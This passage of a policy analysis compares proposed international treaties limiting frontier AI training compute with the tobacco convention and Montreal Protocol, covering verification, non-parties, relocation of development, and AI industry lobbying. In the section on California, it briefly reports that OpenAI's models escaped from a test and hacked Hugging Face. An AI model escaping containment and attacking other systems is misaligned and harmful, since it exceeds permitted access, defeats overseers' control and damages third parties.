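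### What the proposals would limit

Proposals for binding limits usually measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but officials can estimate it in advance, and training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft treaty, proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulating those above 10^21. The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, and a state could leave with six months' notice. It left the creation of an inspection agency to later talks.

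Three more recent proposals differ mainly in how much they forbid. The conditional treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends bans nothing in advance. The paper gives no figure for the treaty's compute threshold, because government AI safety institutes would choose and revise it. The proposals it reviews set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. Above the threshold, the institutes would periodically examine a model's inner workings during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Other auditors would check how well the company protects the model from theft and manages risk. Ideally, the rules would cover military models too.

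The tests are the weak point. The review quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They can reveal some dangers but cannot rule out others, so a model could pass every audit and still be dangerous.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids that problem by banning large training runs outright. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues later revised the draft. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and get approval. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

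These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but work on more capable ones would essentially stop, possibly for decades.

The draft would also require each party, within 120 days, to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone who hid one could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a prohibited one.

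Better methods would erode this safeguard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes two years to train on those 16 chips would take eight months with the next year's methods and less than three months with those of the year after. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train models on ordinary computers. Governments would have to police what some scientists study and publish, which the tobacco convention does not require.

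*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses more on how states would later lift a limit. It assumes that China and NATO members agree to cap training compute, at a level it does not specify. The cap would slow AI progress but not stop it, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

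Finke examined several arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the treaty would end. This omission matters more for AI than for tobacco, because permanent limits on AI could mean giving up a large benefit, while permanent cigarette taxes would not.

### Who would check

The conditional treaty mostly builds on existing bodies. Safety institutes would test models, and cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing those customers use. Governments would trace chips through customs and financial records and use satellites to look for data centres. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

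The If Anyone Builds It draft would create a new agency that could station inspectors at declared sites, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work that operators say their chips have done. If the agency had credible information about a hidden site, its council could order a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

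Much of this has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in place. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says such parallels show that governments have done similar things "to some extent", but not that an AI agreement would be easy.

Finke designs no new system for checking the cap and assumes that the parties could not remotely switch off each other's chips. States would comply mainly because being caught cheating would damage their reputations.

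### States that stay out or leave

The conditional treaty specifies no penalty for states that stay outside it and no terms for leaving. The review does favour using trade and a share in AI's benefits to encourage states to join. It cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Hoffman also led the BMJ study of the tobacco convention.

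The If Anyone Builds It draft is much harsher. Parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make them. If any state, party or not, tried to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A party could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

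Finke expects the parties to press other states to join but plans for some capable ones refusing. A party could withdraw because of "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. In Finke's example, an outsider has bought enough chips to match the leaders and has begun to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a party that reacted at once could stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider were capable of this.

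| | Tobacco convention | *International Agreements on AI Safety* | If Anyone Builds It | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the limits | Mainly demand; production is unlimited | Models above a compute threshold that fail audits | Large training runs, chips and some research | Training compute |
| Verification | Governments report on themselves | Safety institutes, auditors and chip tracking | International inspectors | Left to other proposals |
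| Non-parties | No measures | No specific measures | No AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Pressure to join |
| Withdrawal | After two years, with one year's notice | No terms | One year's notice; large chip clusters removed or disabled | Four months' notice |
| Enforcement | Negotiation; optional arbitration | Governments must pause unsafe projects | Sanctions, loss of chips, force | Mainly reputation |

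A government could leave Finke's agreement faster than it can leave the tobacco convention. That might persuade a cautious government to sign, but companies would have less reason to believe the cap would last.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade clause

Trade restrictions are a middle course between ignoring non-parties and threatening them with force. The best-known example is Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required parties to stop importing ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect in 1989. Parties later had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. They also had to discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for such exports. The parties could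 exempt a non-party from the import bans if it showed that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

A refrigerator company that moved to a non-party to keep using the old chemicals would not have been able to sell its refrigerators in any country that applied the ban. Each new party made the remaining market smaller and the move less attractive. The tobacco convention has no clause that restricts sales in this way.

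Finke reports that the protocol has 197 parties and that none has withdrawn. The trade clause probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from the effects of affordable substitutes and a fund that paid poorer countries' costs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the closest AI equivalent, a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose safeguards an international agency had certified. This is meant to stop any country from becoming a "compute haven", the AI version of a tax haven. A state that later met the standard could buy chips again, much as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-parties that complied.

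Chips suit this kind of control. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, and some steps in making them depend on a single company. They also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

A fuller version could follow the Montreal clause point by point. Besides chips, members could withhold chip-making machines, investment and technical help from non-parties. They could also stop companies in non-parties from renting computing power in member states. Scher and colleagues would permit such rentals under supervision, but consider a ban a possible further restriction. Members could also refuse to buy AI services from non-parties.

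The ban on chip exports would probably be the most effective, because it would make dangerous training harder. A ban on buying AI services would be weaker, since it would not stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Customs officers can find the banned chemicals in a refrigerator, but they cannot tell which AI model helped write a program or design a part. The Montreal parties faced a similar problem with goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and in 1993 they concluded that banning such goods was not feasible.

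China is the larger difficulty. Belfield's agreement builds on American export controls directed largely at China, and he expects the agency that certifies safeguards to consist of US allies at first. Scher and colleagues think no halt can work unless China helps to lead it. Belfield replies that the controls exist anyway and that his agreement would at least offer China a way out of them. That is a fair point, but China could also respond by making more of its own chips and selling them to other countries that the agreement excludes.

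### Sovereignty and the use of force

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to private data centres and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on AI agents and treaties, says that a significant obstacle to AI agreements is monitoring that states may find unpalatable.

Scher and colleagues reply that owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models. Inspections of sites important to national security could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Finke argues that a government that cannot leave an agreement is more likely to cheat. The paper also points out that governments accepted nuclear inspections once they feared nuclear war enough, but this precedent helps only if they come to fear AI as much.

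The use of force against non-parties is harder to defend, because those states never agreed to the rules. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Scher and colleagues add that, with or without a treaty's permission, states would attack a project they thought could kill everyone, so written rules might at least prevent abuse. An attacker would have to explain its action publicly, stop once the danger had passed and submit to a review. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Lawyers disagree about when a state may use force before it is attacked, and few would extend the right to a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous system. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law.

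### Power in the hands of two countries

The first version of the draft spreads power fairly widely. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and every party has a vote at an annual conference. In the revised version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China. Each has a veto, and together they can amend the agreement for all the other parties. Amendments to the tobacco convention, by contrast, bind only the parties that accept them.

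Scher and colleagues defend the change by saying that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can act faster. The council could also admit other powerful states later. This arrangement may make the agreement more attractive to the United States and China, but it gives countries such as India or France a reason to stay out. They would get access to chips in return for joining, but the United States and China could change the terms without them. Belfield expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to make a milder form of this complaint about his own plan.

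### What inspectors could miss

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, yet their draft agreement requires parties to declare any cluster of more than 16. Chips that report on their own use could help, but secure versions may take two to five years to develop.

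Research is easier still to hide, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures would probably expose a secret programme with hundreds of staff. They would be much less likely to expose a small team with a new idea, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not survive if a method that needed far less computing succeeded.

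The revised draft also weakens challenge inspections. It requires the consent of every council member, where the first version required only a majority, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well. That may be realistic, but other parties would have to trust what those services chose to tell them.

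### Whether the United States and China would agree

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. In July 2026, Finke still described efforts towards an international agreement as at a very early stage. At the World Economic Forum that year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would favour slower development, but they doubted an international agreement was feasible.

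Supporters of a halt reply that political will can appear suddenly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the revised agreement suggests that an alarming accident, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change governments' minds. Until then, the two countries could take smaller steps, each of which would be useful even if the next never happened. They could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, set up secure lines between senior officials, and notify each other before major training runs. Later they could test inspection methods together and negotiate limits.

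The reply holds only if leaders who understood the danger would stop. Some might understand it and still think the risk is smaller than MIRI does, or fear a rival's lead more. Waiting for an accident also conflicts with the agreement, which is designed to prevent dangerous models from being trained. If governments acted only after an accident involving a model that people could already copy and run, limits on training would come too late to contain that model, and governments would need the more invasive controls on everyday computing that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

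## Whether frontier AI would move to countries outside a treaty

Some countries would be outside a treaty on frontier AI, at least at first. How much that matters depends on how much development would move to them and how far the resulting harm could spread. If little moved, a framework convention could still achieve most of its aims despite a few gaps in membership. But if a single country outside the treaty could take over the development that all the others gave up, governments would need binding limits and some way to put pressure on non-parties.

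No treaty yet limits how companies train frontier models, so nobody has seen how companies would respond to one. The evidence comes from milder laws, companies' stated plans, and measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### Companies and training sites

Developers say the law affects where they train models. In April 2025 OpenAI told the UK government that companies choose training sites based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Its public summary, *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), describes investment in AI infrastructure as "only possible" where laws clearly support research and development. OpenAI was asking for a broad exception to copyright law, so it had a reason to overstate the risk of losing investment.

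The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts part of the claim. It notes that developers often train models where copyright law is most flexible, but that other factors matter too. Ministers were also unsure that looser rules would bring much investment to Britain. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) describes a review that names skills, computing capacity, energy and land as tighter constraints on British AI than copyright. The agency represents rights holders, so its interest is opposed to OpenAI's.

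Energy supply can also influence where AI developers locate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Anthropic's warning to the US government that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country did not meet their energy needs.

Relocating is a fairly effective way to avoid copyright law, because a company can train a model in a permissive country and then sell it in a strict one. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted UK copyright law to cover models trained abroad, which would remove much of the advantage of relocating. A safety treaty could do the same by applying its rules wherever a company sells its model.

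There is less evidence that whole companies would leave. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up group, in which 43 percent of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so, and Tech Nation also pointed to shortages of specialist staff and of capital for growing companies. Abiri also cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if regulation there became too strict. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and OpenAI still sells its models there.

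In 2026 two leading developers asked for stricter rules in their home state, California. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a state AI safety law it had once opposed. By then its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

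These requests make it less likely that developers would move abroad to avoid any new safety rule, but they don't show that a company would stay if its home country banned its next model. A company may welcome a law that also binds its nearest rivals and lets it keep working.

Some governments hope that firm rules will attract developers. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes Austrian hopes of bringing leading AI companies to the EU by offering legal stability when American politics had disrupted companies such as Anthropic. Toma doubts that regulation can make up for America's advantage in computing power. The same doubt applies to a country that offers weak rules, which would also need data centres and electricity.

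### Selling into a strict market

A company cannot escape the EU's AI Act just by moving its offices or data centres. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they put a system or model on the EU market, or if people in the EU use its outputs. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The tobacco convention's rule on warnings for imported packs is similar.

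Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making some systems comply with the Act could cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17 percent to development costs. A large developer would probably lose far more than €400,000 by giving up its European customers, but a small company with few customers in Europe could save money by withdrawing.

Yew and colleagues expect some companies to distance their products from the EU market, but in 2025 they found little documented avoidance of any kind. That is weak evidence that companies will comply, because the EU AI Act was new and would not take full effect until 2027.

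Companies can also avoid a rule by changing their methods instead of moving. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar traits but were not covered by the rules. AI developers could do something comparable if a treaty limited only the computing used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that developers can now improve a model's results by using more computing each time it runs.

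Market rules have a more serious gap. A company that trains a model outside the EU and uses it only for its own work there has not placed it on the EU market. The EU AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research and has exceptions for open-source projects. A treaty that copied the Act's approach would therefore do little to constrain a secret or military project.

### Staff and chips

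Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and they take their experience with them. Abiri cites a finding that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. He also cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Confidentiality agreements may protect a particular secret, but they do not stop an engineer from using general skills for a new employer.

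These figures show that knowledge can spread, but they are poor evidence that researchers move to escape regulation. The first figure does not show how many of the researchers left China, and most people who change jobs do so for pay or interesting work. A country outside the treaty would also have to attract enough researchers at once to form a capable team.

A shortage of chips would probably limit relocation more than a shortage of staff. Abiri notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, so a smaller country with almost none would have to buy a great deal. But shortages also push developers to use chips more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched an earlier OpenAI model while using chips that American export rules had restricted. It reportedly spent about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American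 competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. A chip shortage can therefore delay a developer outside the treaty without stopping it permanently.

### Copies of open-weight models

An open-weight model can cross borders without any company moving, and no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

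| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

The lag grows after release until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

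Someone in a country outside a treaty can therefore download a model about as good as the best product on sale three or four months earlier. The true lag behind the frontier may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Models with similar overall scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. For example, one may be much better at hacking.

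If a treaty halted the leaders, an outsider would probably need more than three months to overtake everyone else, because followers learn from the leaders' products and published methods. Researchers whom Abiri quotes argue that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. No measurement shows how much longer the lag would be without leaders to follow.

A treaty could slow the supply of new open-weight models only if it covered the countries where developers publish them. That would be politically difficult. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China would also have to join, since the developer of the leading open-weight model is based there.

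### Whether safety rules must drive development away

Both supporters of weak rules and supporters of a worldwide treaty often assume that a country with strict rules will lose its AI industry to others. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes this and criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win a race.

Abiri argues that this belief depends on three premises: that a country that moves faster can keep its lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer even after counting the new dangers that haste creates.

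His evidence against the first premise is strong. On one widely used ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, and still could not keep the gap from narrowing. A country that lost a few months to safety testing would not necessarily fall behind for good.

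On the third premise, he argues that a racing country's rivals soon gain the same dangerous capabilities, because they can copy or steal its models.

The second premise matters most for relocation, and Abiri's evidence for it is more mixed. He cites a scheme in which Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision. Companies in the scheme got permission to enter the market 40 percent faster, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But those companies may have been stronger to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, though the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

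China is a closer comparison, since it has required security assessments of many public AI services since 2023. Abiri reports that the process delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks. Chinese developers kept closing the gap with American ones despite the early delay.

Abiri accepts that bad regulation can do damage. He cites an estimate that American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share. He thinks the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one.

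The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less optimistic. It warns that, without strong international coordination, countries will find it harder to deal with firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. It also notes that a company that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. But the warning about relocation doesn't include an example of a frontier developer that has moved, or an estimate of how many would. The report also lists drawbacks of coordination, including slow negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to try different rules.

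Abiri and the report can both be right, because the incentive to move probably grows as rules get stricter. A clear testing requirement may delay a developer by a few weeks and earn it some trust, but a ban on training larger models would take away the product it hopes to sell, and good drafting would not make up for that. Abiri's examples mostly concern rules that let companies continue under conditions, so they support a treaty with modest common duties much better than they support the claim that a strict cap would drive nobody away.

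Abiri argues that leads in AI are short-lived. If rivals can catch up within months, a country gains little by racing, but a developer outside a treaty could also catch up with the members fairly quickly. Short-lived leads therefore weaken the case for deregulation, but they also make it more important to include every capable country in the treaty. Abiri wants international oversight alongside national rules.

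### Local harm and harm that crosses borders

Tobacco and frontier AI differ most in where they cause harm. Most smoking-related disease occurs in the country where people smoke, so a tobacco treaty still protects its members even if some countries don't join.

Suppose smoking kills 100,000 people a year in each of ten countries. Eight of them join a treaty and cut their deaths by a quarter, which saves 200,000 lives a year. Cigarette companies respond by selling more in the other two. Deaths there would have to double to cancel the gain, and people in the eight member countries would still be better off. Hoffman and colleagues propose, but did not test, that companies shifted their efforts to poorer countries. Even if they are right, a partial treaty can do its members a lot of good.

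Some AI harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, are similarly local. But a severe accident or attack might reach countries that had banned the model responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system can cause harm outside the country where a developer built or trained it. The attack on Hugging Face shows on a small scale how a failure inside one company can affect another. The attack happened over the internet, so distance would have offered little protection.

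*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, calls AI a technology that "does not respect borders". This fairly describes copied model weights, cyberattacks and engineered diseases, but not ordinary commercial services, because a government can fine the provider or block access.

### How much one or two outsiders could matter

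A calculation with invented numbers shows why the amount of relocation matters so much. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a severe accident in a given year, and any such accident would harm every country. The chance that all ten avoid an accident is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 18 percent.

A treaty then stops eight of the developers, and two carry on in countries outside it.

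| Situation | Developers still working | Yearly risk from each | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Treaty, and no work moves | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Treaty, and half the risk moves | 2 | 6% | 12% |
| Treaty, and all the risk moves | 2 | 10% | 19% |

If no work moves, the treaty removes more than three-quarters of the risk. If the two outsiders take over all the work and its risk, the total risk is slightly higher than before the treaty. The treaty stops helping once the risk from each outsider passes about 9.6 percent. A single outsider could also cancel the treaty's benefit, because its chance of an accident would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent if it took on everyone else's risk.

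The table's result depends on several assumptions, including that developers inside the treaty pose no risk. If they kept working under safety rules and each posed a 0.5 percent risk, the chance of an accident with no relocation would be about 8 percent instead of 4 percent.

Whether accidents at different developers are independent matters even more. If all the developers shared a hidden flaw, so that either all of them had an accident or none did, the chance of an accident would be 2 percent whether there were ten developers or two. Stopping eight of them would not reduce that chance, and any increase in risk at the other two would raise it. The developers' risks are probably partly linked, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed models may have some of the same weaknesses.

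The outsiders' risk might also fall, because they would have fewer competitors and so less reason to rush. But a developer that suddenly found itself in the lead might speed up instead.

One argument for a partial treaty is that having fewer developers slows the build-up of risk. If each developer carried a yearly risk of 2 percent, two developers would take five years to reach the 18 percent cumulative risk that ten would reach in one. That delay is valuable if researchers use it to make AI safer, but much less so if outsiders use it to buy chips, hire staff and catch up.

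The evidence suggests that only part of the work would move at first, because countries outside the treaty would lack computing power and many companies would want to keep their customers in member countries. The effect would also depend on which countries joined, because two of them produce most notable AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the United States produced 64.5 percent of these models in 2024 and China 24.2 percent. If both joined, the countries outside the treaty would have to build a frontier industry from a small base. Most of the work could continue without any company moving if the United States stayed out.

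## Whether AI companies could be kept at a distance from AI policy

A treaty on frontier AI could include only what governments agreed to, and AI companies lobby those governments much as cigarette companies do. Article 5.3 is the tobacco convention's protection against such lobbying. Health and climate campaigners have asked for similar rules for other industries, but governments have mostly agreed to less.

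### Alcohol, food and fossil fuels

Ralston and colleagues note that researchers have proposed Article 5.3 as a model for alcohol policy, and as a precedent for keeping fossil fuel and farming companies out of environmental policy. WHO has not gone that far. *What can tobacco control teach us about vested interests in food* (Zhou, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that WHO's rules on working with outside organisations exclude the tobacco and arms industries but only urge caution with food and alcohol companies. In its draft guidance on nutrition, WHO asks governments to weigh the risks and benefits of each contact.

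Food companies can lobby as hard as cigarette companies. In Brazil, leaked plans showed that food and drink companies intended to weaken a proposed warning label for the front of packs. The label Brazil adopted was much smaller than the regulator's original design and used a magnifying glass instead of a stop sign, which had been an option. Even so, Zhou and colleagues accept that food differs from tobacco. The food industry includes many kinds of producer, some of which could switch to healthier products, and governments need to work with companies on matters such as food safety.

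In the campaign over fossil fuels, more than 450 organisations have joined Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition that wants rules against corporate interference in the climate treaties. Efficacy News' *Experts Call for Big Tobacco and Big Polluters to Be Barred* reports that they have so far won a requirement that non-governmental participants in the talks disclose who funds them and confirm that they support the treaty's aims. A company can meet both conditions and still attend, and the rule also seems to leave out members of government delegations.

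Disclosure is easier to agree on because governments do not have to decide which companies are harmful. That decision was fairly simple for tobacco, because a few companies sold one deadly product and their own files showed that they had deceived the public. The decision is harder for food and oil, because everyone buys food and many governments own oil companies or depend on the taxes they pay. Ralston and colleagues add that officials in most fields usually consult businesses and form partnerships with them, so keeping an industry out goes against normal practice.

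### The case for a similar rule

Campaigners have compared technology companies with tobacco companies for some time. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the exclusion of tobacco lobbyists as a precedent. AI companies have since become much more active in politics, most visibly in American elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the founders of the investment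 firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent more in his support. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the networks' total for the election cycle at $79 million across 68 races and reports that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

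It can also be hard to see where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

In Europe the lobbying is less public. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. One of their targets was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part in the drafting. But *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the European Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged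 access as the process neared its end. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

The Commission then proposed loosening the AI Act itself in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* compares the package with what technology companies had asked for. A match between the two is suggestive but doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because the Commission was also worried about Europe's competitiveness and might have made similar proposals anyway.

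### Research on influence

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, cigarette companies paid for research through a council that claimed to support independent science. By 1986 the council had spent over $130 million, much of it on subjects unrelated to smoking. Its lawyers rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous, and it funded research that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

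Researchers examined the published CVs of computer scientists at four leading North American universities to see how far AI research depends on company money. Among the 33 who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 19 had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. The number rose to 32 when the researchers included student funding and past jobs.

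The second figure counts an old internship the same as a large current grant, so it is less alarming than it looks. The first is uncertain because another 16 AI ethics researchers did not publish enough information about their funding. Depending on what they received, the true share with direct funding could be between 39 and 71 percent. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to distort research. Lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release files that revealed their motives, and no comparable files exist for technology companies.

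Two studies look at influence on policy more directly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation. That count doesn't measure how much capture there is, because the list includes hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules, which companies can do without influencing any regulator. The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no label in common until they discussed it.

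For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interview sessions in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the sessions, the experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade officials that regulation would hand victory to China. Direct lobbying came up in 13 sessions and influence over academics in 10. Donations came up in only four, but the interviews took place before the super PACs existed. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none, though most also thought that companies had not captured American AI policy at that point.

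Taken together, this is good evidence that AI companies have unusual access to policymakers and use it, but weaker evidence that they get what they want.

### The case against exclusion

Smoking has almost no benefits that a government would want to protect, while AI already helps people with tasks such as writing software and doing research. Abdalla and Abdalla call their own comparison imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. A rule that treated AI developers like cigarette makers could lead governments to overlook the harm of blocking useful products.

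Regulators also need information that the companies hold. A health ministry can learn nearly everything it needs about cigarettes from doctors and independent laboratories, but the developer of a frontier model controls the model, its training records and the results of internal tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that this gap in knowledge, together with rapid change and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture. Regulators therefore have reason both to keep talking to the companies and to distrust what they say. A legal right to demand information would help with both, since companies could no longer choose what to share.

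Some AI companies ask for regulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in California in 2026. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the rival election spending to competing visions of AI's future within the industry. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about why companies support rules. One thought some companies cared about public safety. Another suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. A government should therefore judge such a proposal on its content, which requires hearing the proposal.

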